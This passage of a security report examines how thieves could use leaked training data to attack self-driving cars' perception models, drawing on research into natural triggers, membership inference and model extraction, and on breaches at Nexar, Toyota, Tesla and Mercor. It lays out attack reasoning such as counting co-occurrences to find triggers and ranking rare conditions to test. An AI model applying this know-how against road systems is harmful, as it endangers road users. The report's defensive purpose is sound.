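Even if the forgery works only 20 per cent of the time in each stretch, the car accepts it on 67 per cent of approaches.

Wang and colleagues used the same reasoning to recalculate the success of attacks by someone who has the target model and so does not need its training data. On a research model, one attack's average success fell from 56.8 to 6.6 per cent, another's from 47.5 to 5.2, and the third's from 87.1 to 45.1. A simple memory can therefore reduce the success of attacks that hide signs by more than secrecy about the data did in any of the experiments described here.

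Memory can't explain all of the failures on the cars. The one car without it also resisted every attack, and both successes were against a car that stores stop signs. Maps played no part, because the researchers had only just put up the signs, on the roof of a car park. Wang and colleagues also loofor evidence of sensor fusion, in which a system combines the camera with other sources, and found none in the manuals and websites of the brands they tested. The remaining possible causes are the unknown architecture, the unknown training data, the camera and the image processing. The attacker lacked the makers' data in all 30 combinations. The two successes show that public data is sometimes enough, but nobody can tell from these tests how many of the 28 failures would have been successes with the makers' data.

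Zhang and colleagues ran a field test in which the attacker had complete knowledge of the models. They put printed patches on a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. The patches had reduced detection almost to zero in digital tests, but they stopped working when the drone was above about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers also calculated that a patch that works in 99 per cent of video frames would still expose the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. Having the training data would not have helped this attacker, because the limit was distance. A car's camera gets much closer to a road sign, so distance gives the car less protection.

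### What withholding the data is worth

In the RAND figures, an attacker without the training data still achieves 92 per cent of the effect he would have with it if he knows the architecture, and 96 per cent if he doesn't. If perception models behaved like the small network behind those figures, keeping their data secret would hardly reduce the success of evasion attacks. The results on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet suggest that secrecy matters more where there are many classes and few pictures of each. A sign database probably has many classes and, at least for its rarer signs, few pictures of each. Outsiders would also find the rarer signs hardest to photograph in large numbers.

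Secrecy also makes the attacker's planning harder. He has to build his own dataset, he can't rehearse on the maker's test scenes, and he doesn't know whether his attack will be one of the more effective runs. If he has only one chance to put a patch on a sign, this uncertainty may be a reason to give up or choose a cruder method.

In the RAND test, attacks that used the training data and architecture caused a drop of 63 points, compared with 65 for attacks that used the model's own parameters. A maker that spends its security budget on guarding the model file but keeps the training data on a less secure server would therefore gain very little, especially as attackers can often guess the architecture. Zhang and colleagues recommend protecting both the data and the details of the implementation. An intruder who reaches either may not bother with perturbations. According to *Surveying the Operational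 Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), conventional cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones, provided the attacker has access.

Car makers can run their own tests instead of relying on figures from CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues advise the Department of Defense to repeat their test on the models it uses, and a car maker is in a good position to do the same because it has the data that outsiders lack. It could train one surrogate on its own database and another on public recordings, print a patch from each, and drive a test car past both. The difference in the patches' success would show how much a thief would gain from the database, for that model and type of sign.

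## Attacks on gaps and accidental patterns in the data

An attacker who has copied a training database can read it to find out which situations it hardly covers and what the maker told its annotators to ignore. He can then stage such a situation or wait for one to occur. The car's camera records an ordinary scene that the model handles badly, so the attacker needs neither a surrogate model nor a computed perturbation.

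### Rare conditions and the average error

A model's average error is the sum of its errors in each condition, weighted by how common the condition is:

average error = Σ pᵢ eᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of traffic in condition i, and eᵢ is how often the model fails in it. Suppose a perception model misses 2 per cent of vehicles in ordinary traffic but 60 per cent in low sun on a wet road, which makes up 0.1 per cent of traffic. The rare condition adds only 0.06 percentage points to the average error rate of 2.06 per cent. In a test set of 10,000 vehicles, about ten would be in that condition, and they would account for six of roughly 206 errors. An engineer who looks only at the average will hardly notice those six errors, but an attacker who chooses those conditions can expect the model to miss 60 per cent of vehicles.

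*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a paper by engineers at the supplier Bosch, describes risk as exposure multiplied by severity, where exposure is how often a situation occurs. An attacker raises the exposure. A failure that was tolerable because it occurred once in a thousand encounters can occur every time on a road the attacker has prepared. Abrecht and colleagues consider average metrics insufficient for safety and point to slice-based evaluation, which measures performance separately for each group or condition.

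*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) considers an attacker who deliberately puts a previously unseen object in front of a vehicle. It rates the impact as high, the feasibility as medium because the input is rare, and the resulting risk as high. These ratings are expert judgements, not test results, and the feasibility rating does not depend on what the attacker knows about the data. An attacker who can look up which objects are missing from the data has an easier task, so a maker whose database has leaked would have reason to raise that rating.

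### Objects in unusual poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, measured how badly an image classifier can do on views outside its training data. They rendered 3D models of 20 vehicles and 10 street objects against a plain background. The classifier Inception-v3 got 83 per cent of the pictures right when the objects were shown from common angles. When the researchers turned and moved the objects at random, the median object was classified correctly in only 3 per cent of poses. Rotating an object by about 8 degrees from a pose the classifier had recognised could make it fail.

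Most of these poses would never occur on a road, so the 97 per cent failure rate is a poor guide to how the model would perform in traffic. The rate gives a bus floating upside down in the distance the same weight as one lying on its side after a crash. Some of the poses do occur, though, and the researchers found online photographs of vehicles in such positions that the model also got wrong.

They then selected poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence and tried them on other models. AlexNet and another classifier trained on the same ImageNet pictures misclassified 99.9 and 99.4 per cent of them, respectively. But AlexNet also misclassified 99.67 per cent of random poses, so selecting the poses on another model barely raised its failure rate. The result for YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different collection, is more informative, because it misclassified 75.5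 per cent of the selected poses, which suggests that separately collected datasets can share a gap. Alcorn and colleagues think a likely reason is that people tend to photograph objects from the same few angles. They add that the models may also be unable to cope with slight changes even to familiar poses.

Networks have improved since 2018. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), four of five newer networks recognised all 51 upright objects and the fifth missed one, but people with unlimited viewing time still clearly beat them on the unusual poses.

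Similar failures occur in driving scenes. *Abductive Ego-View Accident Video Understanding for Safe Driving Perception* (2024) shows frames from accident videos in which four detectors all missed a cyclist and a pedestrian whose posture was distorted. These are selected examples and give no failure rate, but a car urgently needs to detect a person who is falling.

Attackers can easily stage some difficult conditions. *PaniCar* (2025) reports that flashing emergency lights made four detectors' confidence in recognising an emergency vehicle fluctuate widely, sometimes falling below a reasonable detection threshold. An attacker needs only a set of lights to try this, and training on more pictures of flashing lights may or may not fix the problem.

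### Natural triggers

A model can also learn misleading patterns from what a database contains. If an object often appears next to one class, the model may treat the object as evidence for that class, which makes the object a natural trigger. Abrecht and colleagues mention a network that classified a picture of a monkey as a person after somebody pasted a guitar over it, presumably because guitars in photographs usually appear with people.

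An attacker can look for such objects by counting. In an invented database of 100,000 pictures of speed-limit signs, 10,000 show a 60 km/h limit. A flashing amber lamp appears in 1,000 pictures, and 900 of those show 60 km/h. The useful number is the ratio

P(60 | lamp) / P(60) = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9

60 km/h signs are nine times as common in the pictures with a lamp as in the whole database, so a model can lower its training loss by using the lamp as a clue. The attacker would try putting a lamp beside a 30 km/h sign. The count alone doesn't establish that this would work, because the digits may be so clear that the model doesn't use the lamp. To find out, the attacker can train a surrogate model, paste lamps into pictures of 30 km/h signs and count how many it classifies as 60 km/h.

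Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, automated a related search on two public image collections, ImageNet and Open Images. They built a graph that links object classes, weighting each link by the number of pictures that contain both classes. Classes with many strong links are candidate triggers. The search found everyday objects such as jeans, chain-link fences, doormats and wheels. It needs labels for every object in a picture, which Open Images has but software had to generate for ImageNet. A driving database already has many such labels.

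Before training, Wenger and colleagues changed the labels of pictures containing the trigger to a class of their choice. The resulting models assigned 68 per cent of trigger pictures to that class, compared with 0 per cent for models trained without the changed labels. The 68 per cent therefore measures the success of a planted backdoor, and only their search for trigger objects applies to clean data. The 0 per cent doesn't show that clean models are safe, because the target class was arbitrary and the original pictures may have contained no link between jeans and that class. The search also favours objects that appear with many classes, whereas the attacker in the speed-limit example wants one that appears mostly with a single class.

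Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, downloaded 56 clean, normally trained models and found 315 triggers, at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9 per cent of the picture made one image classifier assign 93.82 per cent of the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures to the class the researchers wanted. In a model that rates film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the rating of 90 per cent of the test samples. A plausible explanation is that the training text contained the name of the review site Rotten Tomatoes, or the insult behind it, in which case somebody reading the data might have guessed the trigger.

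Tao and colleagues attacked clean models without searching the training data. They found their triggers by optimisation, with access to the model and a few sample inputs, and they attribute most of the triggers to the composition of the datasets. If they are right, a surrogate trained on stolen data should share many triggers with the target, but the experiments described here don't test that. Wenger and colleagues searched the data but didn't attack a clean model. An attack on a car that combines the two approaches remains a reasonable worry, but it has no measured success rate.

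### What annotators leave out

Labelling rules can reveal weaknesses that the pictures don't. Suppose annotators must not draw a box around a pedestrian who is more than 80 per cent hidden. Ordinary detector training treats an area without a box as background, so detecting the hidden pedestrian raises the loss, and the model learns not to detect such pedestrians. If annotators instead mark the area as one to ignore, training skips it and the model learns nothing from it.

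The maker's test set normally follows the same labelling rules. Missing an unlabelled pedestrian therefore doesn't count as an error, and even a slice-based evaluation can show a perfect score. An attacker who reads the rules may learn of a weakness that the maker's own figures don't show.

Missing classes have a similar effect. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) points out that designers build detectors to find relevant street-level objects such as pedestrians, vehicles and signs. A car may therefore drive on towards a dead animal or something that has fallen from a building. An attacker with the class list can choose an obstacle that isn't on it, although a separate model for free space may still detect that the road is blocked. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that adding a detector for unknown objects doesn't help if the perception model, focused on lanes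 and the vehicle ahead, never passes on the relevant part of the scene.

Merged classes matter because the car uses the label to plan. Abrecht and colleagues note that many datasets contain no electric scooters, so a detector will generally classify scooter riders as pedestrians. In two seconds, a rider at 20 km/h covers 11 metres and a pedestrian walks about 3. A system that predicts walking pace from the label will therefore misjudge where the rider will be, unless it uses the measured speed to correct the prediction.

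Keeping the class list secret gave little protection against computed perturbations, but it helps more against these attacks because the list is the attacker's main source of information. This conclusion is based on how training works, not on a tested attack planned from a maker's labelling guide.

### What the data saves an outsider

Attackers can find many weak points without the training data. Alcorn and colleagues needed only purchased 3D models and public networks. In *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024) used an image generator to produce 1,200 street scenes, varying the position, angle, type and colour of two cars. They made nine versions of each scene to tell consistent failures from flukes. In one example, the small detector YOLOv5n gave a partly hidden car a probability of 32 per cent, which dropped to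 0 when slightly more of the car was hidden.

This method needs no training data, but it needs a detector that can process thousands of pictures. An attacker targeting a production car has only the car itself or a surrogate detector. A surrogate trained on the attacker's own pictures will share the gaps that nearly every collection has, such as overturned buses. It won't reliably share the gaps that come from the manufacturer's choice of countries, seasons and test routes. To find those, the attacker needs the manufacturer's data or many trials.

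An invented example shows how many test drives an attacker might save by knowing the training data. He has a list of 200 conditions, and the model fails 60 per cent of the time in two of them. He tests each condition three times on a real car, which has a 94 per cent chance (1 − 0.4³) of exposing a weak one. If he tests them in random order, he reaches the first weak condition after 67 conditions on average, or about 200 drives. If the database shows that ten conditions are almost absent, and both weak ones are among them, he can test those ten first and needs about 11 drives on average.

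The attacker saves less effort if rarity in the data doesn't reliably predict failure. A model may recognise a purple lorry although it has never seen one, and it may fail in a condition that the database covers well. Counting pictures shortens the attacker's list of conditions to test, but the attacker still has to test the model. Error reports from cars on the road are a better guide because they record actual failures.

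### Coverage analysis and targeted collection

The maker has the deployed model and the current data, so it can run the same search before the attacker does, and it can retrain the model. Boreiko and his co-authors, two of whom work at Bosch, designed their method to find errors before deployment.

Adding examples to the training data works well for a gap that somebody has identified. When Alcorn and colleagues added misclassified poses to AlexNet's training data, its error on random poses of the same 30 objects fell from 99.67 to 6.7 per cent. On seven objects they had held back, the error was still 89.2 per cent. Pictures of one overturned school bus may therefore not teach a model to recognise another, so the maker needs varied examples for each gap. The maker also has to look for every gap, because an attacker needs only one.

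Coverage analysis makes the search systematic. Engineers start from the operational design domain, because they can't tell from the database alone what it lacks. They list attributes such as weather, light, road type, object and degree of occlusion, give each a set of values, and count the scenes for each combination. Ten attributes with five values each produce nearly 9.8 million full combinations, more than anyone could fill. They produce only 1,125 combinations of two values from different attributes, such as snow with a cyclist, so checking every pair is realistic. Checking pairs can still miss a failure that needs three values at once.

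The engineers then measure the error for each combination that has enough test pictures. If the system fails on six out of ten pictures, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31 to 83 per cent. Ten pictures are therefore enough to suggest a problem, but too few to show later that a repair has worked. If the maker suspects that the labelling rules are too narrow, it has to relabel part of the test set under broader rules, because testing against the existing labels can't detect the problem.

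Targeted collection fills the gaps that this analysis finds. Abbaspour and colleagues describe it as a sequence of decisions about where to drive next, made to cover the most missing requirements in the fewest kilometres. One winter trip might supply snow, darkness and rural roads. They suggest synthetic data for scenes too dangerous to record. One such dataset, Adver-City, recreates hazardous road layouts from accident reports and adds glare and heavy fog.

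A maker can also use active learning, in which annotators label the scenes the model is least certain about. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht et al., 2021) cautioned that researchers had not sufficiently demonstrated the method in real data collection. It also reported that networks often classify unfamiliar inputs with high confidence. Active learning can therefore pass over scenes that are missing from the training data, so it can't replace a list drawn up from the operational design domain.

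The maker has to break the correlation behind a natural trigger. In the example with the amber lamp, adding about 8,800 pictures of lamps next to other speed limits would bring the ratio down from 9 to 1. Pasting lamps into existing pictures would be cheaper. Tao and colleagues instead retrained models on the triggers they had found, which removed the vulnerabilities they studied and reduced accuracy by less than 2 per cent.

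Abrecht and colleagues warn that adding data for under-represented cases may affect performance on other cases, so the maker has to repeat the whole evaluation after retraining. They also expect some gap between the data and the real world to remain, partly because the world changes, as it did when electric scooters appeared.

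## How training data gets out

An attacker needs some of the training data to count rare scenes or train a surrogate model on the maker's own pictures. He may steal it or find it on a badly configured server, and he can learn a lot about it from public datasets and conference talks. He can also query the trained model to learn about its data, or extract the model from a car and work without the data.

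### Exposed storage

Nexar, a company that makes dashcams, had one of the largest known leaks of driving video. According to Nexar's *Report on a Recent Data Incident*, its monitoring detected unusual access to its cloud storage on 28 August 2025. The cameras uploaded their system logs through a cloud account. That account should only have been able to write logs, but it could also list Nexar's other storage areas and read files in at least one, which held video recordings. Malwarebytes' *Nexar dashcam video database hacked* adds that every camera contained the key to this account and that a hacker found more than 130 terabytes of data. Nexar restricted the account almost six days after the first alarm.

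Whether the recordings were training data depends on who was using them. Nexar describes the files only as video recordings that don't identify anyone. But it also runs a benchmark on its dashcam videos that tests how well AI models understand driving incidents, so recordings of this kind are used in AI development. Somebody who copied the files would have a huge sample of real traffic, but not a car maker's labels or selection of scenes, neither of which is mentioned in either account.

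Five days later, Nexar found that a second intruder had used an old account without two-factor authentication to export a page listing customers' names and email addresses from the company's internal wiki. Many companies keep their labelling guides and dataset specifications in the same kind of wiki. An attacker looking for classes missing from the training data could learn more from one page of these documents than from many terabytes of unlabelled video.

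SC Media's *Over 2.1M Toyota Japan customers' data exposed in decade-long breach* reports that a cloud misconfiguration exposed the location data of 2.15 million customers from November 2013 to April 2023. Outsiders may also have been able to see video that drive recorders had taken outside vehicles. Powell (2023) dates the video's exposure from November 2016 to April 2023 and says the video came from services for corporate customers. Neither source mentions any use of the video for training. Toyota's *再発防止策のご報告* (2023), its report on preventing a recurrence, explains that an employee set a cloud server to public by mistake and that staff stored personal data on servers that were already public. Toyota found no evidence of misuse.

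Volkswagen's software subsidiary Cariad also exposed movement data from about 800,000 electric cars. heise online's *Stored in the cloud* describes the data as easy to access. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that the locations were precise for 460,000 of the cars and that Cariad designs sensors for driver assistance. The exposed records were again customer data, which show where people drive but reveal little about what a perception model has learned. However, a company that leaves one set of vehicle data open may well store another in the same way.

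### Labellers and other insiders

Annotators don't need to break in to get training data, because their job is to look at it. In *Tesla workers shared sensitive images and videos from customer cars* (The National, 2023), a Reuters investigation, nine former employees said that groups of Tesla staff passed around recordings from customers' cars on the company's internal chat system between 2019 and 2022. Some recordings showed crashes, and others showed funny road signs that labellers had turned into memes. Seven of the former employees said their software could show where a recording was made.

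Tesla's labellers handled training data, so this case involves actual training data, but the evidence shows sharing only within the company. Reuters could not obtain any of the pictures, and the former employees said they had kept none. Several of them also said that managers sometimes cracked down on sharing in open channels, after which it continued in private chats.

The labelling assignments are more useful to an attacker than the memes. Teslas on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, had trouble backing out of garages and got confused by shadows and garden hoses, so Tesla asked some labellers to mark objects in videos recorded inside garages. Anybody who received that assignment could work out what the current model was bad at without seeing the model or the rest of the database. Tesla eventually solved the problem, so the information was useful only for a while, but labellers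 could presumably learn about new problems from later assignments.

Tesla originally outsourced this labelling to Samasource, a non-profit that had about 400 people working for Tesla in Nairobi in 2016. Tesla later brought the work in-house because it was unhappy with the quality, and by 2021 the department had more than 1,000 people. The chat groups came from this in-house department. The move gave Tesla control over the labellers' computers and contracts but hardly reduced the number of people who could see the recordings.

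### Suppliers

A supplier that works for several companies can lose data from all of them at once. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mercor, a training-data supplier, confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data. The attackers got in through a tampered version of LiteLLM, an open-source software library. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which build language models, but none of the customers named is a driving developer. *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the breach may also have revealed how the customers train their models, and that Meta suspended its work with Mercor. For a car maker, the equivalent information would be the dataset specification and the labelling rules.

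Intruders obtained internal credentials at Fireworks AI, a cloud provider that runs and trains open-source models. They accessed datasets and incomplete model weights belonging to a limited number of customers, according to ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach*. The stolen files included Uber drivers' licences. Uber had alerts on the cloud storage concerned, but none went off because the intruders used valid credentials and normal data connections. A maker that relies on detecting the theft of its database therefore needs to watch for unusual volumes and times of access as well as for unknown users.

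Fireworks first announced that it had found no evidence of access to datasets or training data, but later corrected this, as TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* shows. The intruders apparently wanted to use the company's computing capacity at other people's expense, and their access to the datasets was incidental. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, was broken into in July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and no evidence of tampering with the public ones.

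### What the record of thefts leaves out

Thefts from car makers are common, but most of the known ones involve files other than training data. The ransomware group Qilin claimed to have copied 4 terabytes from a Nissan design studio, and TechRadar's *Attackers claim they hacked Nissan's design studio and stole 4TB of data* (2025) lists 3D designs, reports, photos and videos. Another group, 8Base, claimed to have invoices, personnel files and confidentiality agreements from Volkswagen. Volkswagen confirmed an incident but said its IT systems were unaffected, according to ITPro's *Volkswagen confirms security 'incident' amid ransomware breach claims*. Neither list includes training data, and both groups had a reason to exaggerate.

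Upstream's *Ransomware Attacks on Automotive and Smart Mobility More Than Doubled in 2025* (2026) counts 494 publicly reported incidents in the sector in 2025, of which 68 per cent involved data or privacy breaches. Upstream sells protection against such incidents, and its percentage doesn't separate training data from customer data.

No outsider is known to have obtained a car maker's labelled training database in any of these cases, but such a theft could go unreported. Companies usually disclose a breach because it exposed people's names, addresses or licences and the law requires them to notify those people. If a thief copied half a million labelled images of road signs with the faces already blurred, the company might have nobody to notify, and the thief would have no reason to publish the images if he meant to use them.

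### Public datasets and shared backbones

Much of what an attacker wants to know about driving data is free to download. Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from 50 cities, mostly in Germany, has 5,000 finely labelled pictures. Its makers recorded by day and avoided bad weather. nuScenes has 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore, and its developers have published the instructions they gave to annotators. The University of California, Berkeley released BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving videos from Nexar's cameras. A good deal of Nexar's video was therefore public years before anyone broke into the company's storage.

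Most of these collections are licensed for research only, so a car maker can't simply train its product on them. An attacker can use their labelled pictures to train a surrogate model, and can also learn from them what people who build such databases tend to label and leave out. If several public collections have no class for electric scooters, a private one may lack it too, particularly if it started from the same class list.

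A shared backbone makes the attacker's surrogate model more similar to the target. The backbone is the large first part of a vision network, which turns pixels into general features such as edges, textures and shapes. Engineers usually start with a backbone that somebody else has trained on a big public image collection such as ImageNet, then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on their own data. The attacker can download the same backbone, so his surrogate and the target begin with identical parameters in most of their layers.

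*With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (2018) examined an attacker who knew which public model a private one had been built on, but had neither the private model's parameters nor its training data. The attacker altered a picture until the public layers represented it in almost the same way as a picture of a different class, and the private model then often confused the two as well. The attack worked well when the engineers had retrained only the last layers, and much less well when they had retrained the whole network. A carmaker with a large database will normally retrain the whole network, so the attack should be much less effective against a production car. It could still matter for a small supplier that has few pictures of its own.

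### Talks and papers about private data

Engineers describe their private databases in public to recruit staff, impress investors and get credit for their work. At a computer-vision conference in June 2021, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's senior director of AI, said that the company had collected a million ten-second videos with six billion labels to train a network that estimates the distance and speed of other vehicles. He said that customer cars had sent in these videos when one of 221 triggers fired. He showed some of the triggers, including disagreement between camera and radar, entering or leaving a tunnel, and objects such as canoes on the roof of another car.

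These triggers show where engineers expected the model to struggle. From a half-hour talk, the audience learned which conditions to try first, much as the labellers did from the garage assignment. The list is now out of date, and Tesla collected the videos to fix those weaknesses. Abbaspour and colleagues reveal less when they describe how Qualcomm specifies its data, because they name the kinds of requirement but not which ones are unmet. Other companies could likewise publish how they look for gaps and keep the current list private.

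### Asking the model what it was trained on

A model tends to be slightly more confident about pictures it was trained on than about similar ones it has never seen. Membership inference uses this difference to work out whether a given record was in the training data. This is difficult because a model will be highly confident about an easy picture, such as a clear, frontal picture of a stop sign, whether or not it was trained on it.

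The likelihood-ratio test, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), corrects for this by asking how a particular picture x would score in both situations. The attacker trains many surrogate models, half of them with x in their data and half without it. He notes the score s that each one gives to the correct label of x, on a scale that stretches out the differences near 100 per cent. This gives him two groups of scores, and he fits a bell curve to each. Then he reads off the target model's score for x and calculates

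Λ(x) = p(s | x in D) / p(s | x not in D)

The numerator is how likely that score is under models trained with x, and the denominator is how likely it is under models trained without x. Suppose the scores average 6 with x and 4 without it, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If x scores 6.5, Λ is about 20, so the score is about twenty times as likely if x was in the training data. The attacker declares x a member when Λ exceeds a threshold, which he sets high if he wants few false alarms.

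How far an attacker can trust the answer also depends on how many of his candidates are members. For example, he might test 10,000 pictures with a method that recognises 5 per cent of members and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of non-members.

| Members among the candidates | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Flagged pictures that are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 250 | 5 | 98% |
| One in a hundred | 5 | about 10 | 34% |

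Both rows use the same test. If half the candidates are in the database, nearly every hit is correct, but if only one in a hundred is, two out of three hits are wrong. Researchers usually report results for the first case, while an attacker with a hard drive full of street scenes is more likely to face the second.

Carlini and colleagues identified 8.4 per cent of the training images in CIFAR-10 and 27.6 per cent in CIFAR-100, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. A network has to memorise more when it sees few examples of each class, as in CIFAR-100. That would also explain why shared data helped evasion attacks only on datasets with many classes. It suggests that images of rare road signs are both the easiest to identify as training data and the most useful to an attacker.

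Membership inference also works on models for street scenes. *Segmentations-Leak* (2020) tested it on segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel, using datasets such as Cityscapes. These models output a map of scores for each picture instead of a single number, and the pattern of errors across the map helped the attacker recognise pictures from the training data. However, researchers have studied classifiers far more than driving models. A production model trained with only a few passes over a very large database should also memorise less than the models in these tests.

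To use the method, an attacker who wants to mislead a car must already have the record he is testing for. His own photograph of a sign was never in the maker's database, even if the maker recorded the same sign, so he learns little by testing for it. He also needs the model's scores, which a car doesn't show to its driver, and enough data of the right kind to train dozens or hundreds of surrogate models.

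An attacker can learn more by testing a whole collection. If he suspects that a maker used a particular public dataset, he can run the test above on 10,000 pictures from it. He should get about 500 hits if the maker trained on them and about 10 if it didn't. Even a test that misses 95 per cent of training pictures is easily good enough to distinguish the two cases, provided its false-alarm rate holds for those pictures. If the maker did use the dataset, he then knows that he already has an exact copy of part of the training data. He could use the same check to find out whether a maker had trained its product on a batch of leaked dashcam video. Makers can weaken the signal by training with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single record.

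### Pictures recovered from the model

Model inversion does not require candidate records. The attacker starts with a blank or random picture and changes it step by step until the model assigns it to a chosen class with very high confidence. Evasion attacks use the same gradient method with a different starting point. In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart used model inversion on a face-recognition model and obtained recognisable portraits of people in its training data, knowing only their names.

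Inversion worked because each class was one person, so a picture typical of the class "Anna" looks like Anna. Doing the same for the class "60 km/h" only produces a picture of a 60 km/h sign, which the attacker could already recognize. Inversion threatens the privacy of people in the data much more than it helps someone plan an attack on a perception model.

Reconstruction attacks try to recover the actual training records. Haim, Vardi and colleagues showed in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) that a small network's parameters can contain enough information to recover some of its training images. Their networks were trained on a few hundred images to distinguish only two classes. We can infer little from this about whether reconstruction would work on a perception model trained on millions of scenes, which is a very different target.

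Image generators are a more realistic worry. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues chose the 350,000 most frequently duplicated pictures in the training data of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. They needed the captions for the attack, and after using them to generate 175 million images, they found only about a hundred near-copies of training pictures. But developers of driving systems now train video generators on their recordings to produce synthetic scenes. Consecutive frames of a drive are nearly identical, so the training data will contain many near-duplicates unless someone removes them. A maker that shares such a generator with its suppliers should check whether it reproduces real recordings.

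### The model in the car

All of these methods try to recover the training data from the model, but an attacker who has the model may not need the data. Every customer's car contains the trained parameters, because it has to run the model without waiting for a server, and the customer can keep the car in a garage for as long as he likes.

Researchers have repeatedly gained access to Tesla's driver-assistance computer. In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Tencent's Keen Security Lab used its access to study how the system processed camera images. It then switched on a car's wipers by showing the camera a computed picture, and led a car towards the opposite lane by placing small stickers on the road. Tesla replied that it had already fixed the security hole the researchers had used, and that a driver could override the steering at any time. Kühnapfel, Werling and Jacob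 of the Technical University of Berlin reported in *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023) that they had obtained full administrator rights on a later version of the computer and could extract code and user data, including a deleted video.

Administrator rights don't guarantee a usable copy of the model, because a manufacturer can encrypt the parameters and decrypt them only inside a protected chip. An attacker who recovers the parameters can compute perturbations directly on the target model, so he needs neither a surrogate nor the training data. He still has to account for the effects of printing and weather, and for cars that store the signs they have already detected.

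The training data is also much less useful for finding gaps if the attacker can run the model. He can put a hundred thousand street scenes through it overnight and keep the ones it gets wrong, instead of using rare scenes in the data to guess where it might fail. The labelling rules might still lead him to test something he wouldn't have thought of, and a list of known errors would save him computing time.

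An attacker needs only one car to extract the model, because a manufacturer normally installs the same model in every car with the same hardware and software version. An update replaces the model, but the attacker's car receives the update too, so he can repeat the extraction unless the manufacturer has fixed the vulnerability.

### Price and yield

Public material costs almost nothing, and an attacker can build a working surrogate from it in a few weeks. In tests by Wang and colleagues, attacks prepared this way succeeded in two of 30 combinations on production cars. That may be enough for an attacker who doesn't mind which brand he hits, but it is a poor basis for attacking one particular model.

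An open server takes even less effort than a surrogate, but the attacker can't choose whose server is open. It usually holds raw video or customer data without labels. A labeller can provide the rules, the classes and a fair idea of what the maker is currently trying to fix, which such a server lacks. Given the pay AFP reported from Medellín, a bribe needn't be large. Each labeller sees only part of the database, but that may be enough for an attack that relies on a missing class or a known weakness.

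Membership inference and reconstruction require a lot of computing and access to the model's scores or parameters. Membership inference only tells attackers whether pictures they already have were in the training data, and reconstruction recovers a handful of blurred copies. An attacker with the means to use either against a perception model would do better to attack the model directly.

Extracting the model from a vehicle requires a car, specialist equipment and people who know how to use it. Few criminals will do this to tamper with a road sign, but a government or a well-funded group could, and they would learn more from the model than from a complete copy of the database. Keeping the data secret therefore protects a maker mainly against attackers who can't open the car's computer. Against those who can, it only delays the search for weak points, and only if they haven't already run that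 search on the model.

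## Keeping the training database confidential

A maker that wants to keep its data from thieves can start with NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, and with partner agencies at home and in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends ten practices, including access control, encryption and secure deletion. Its three detailed chapters deal with the data supply chain, poisoning and data drift, and none deals with theft. The maker therefore has to work out for itself how to keep data secret at each step of the learning pipeline. For the recording of the speed-limit sign, the steps look like this:

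| Step | Who can read the recording | Main protection | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the car | Anyone who breaks into its computer | Short clips, random identifiers | Video not yet encrypted, and the sign itself |
| Upload | Holders of the maker's private key | Authenticated encryption | Time and size of each transfer |
| Storage | Accounts with that dataset's key | Separate keys, split holdings | Whatever a hijacked account can open |
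| Labelling | Annotators and their supervisors | Isolated workplaces, mixed tasks | What people remember or photograph |
| Training | The training program and those who control its code | Confidential computing | The finished model |
| Deletion | Anyone who kept a decrypted copy | Destruction of the keys | Decrypted copies and trained models |

### In the car and during upload

Minimising data means that the car sends only the data engineers need. If they are short of footage of speed-limit signs in rain, the car can send the few seconds in which a sign is visible instead of two minutes of video. Makers also have reasons to collect more. Abbaspour and colleagues mention that a maker may want spare data in case some is lost, or may need the same data for several projects.

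Pseudonymisation replaces the car's identity with a random code. If the car uses a new code for every trip, the codes don't link recordings from different trips. The coordinates are harder to deal with, because an attacker can use them to check whether the maker ever recorded a particular junction. The maker could store only a rough area with the recording and use a secret key to turn the exact position into a code. Software could still recognise two recordings of the same spot. The key is essential because an attacker could quickly compute an unkeyed code for each of Germany's roughly 36 million squares of 100 by 100 metres.

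Before the upload, the car generates a random key, encrypts the recording with it, and encrypts that key with the maker's public key. Only the maker's private key can decrypt the random key, so someone who later opens the car can't decrypt what it has sent. The NSA calls AES-256 the de facto standard for encryption. Authenticated encryption also adds a tag computed from the recording, which lets the maker reject a recording altered in transit.

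The car's cloud account should be able to add files and do nothing else. In the Nexar leak, every camera contained the key to an account that could also read stored video.

### Separate keys and split holdings

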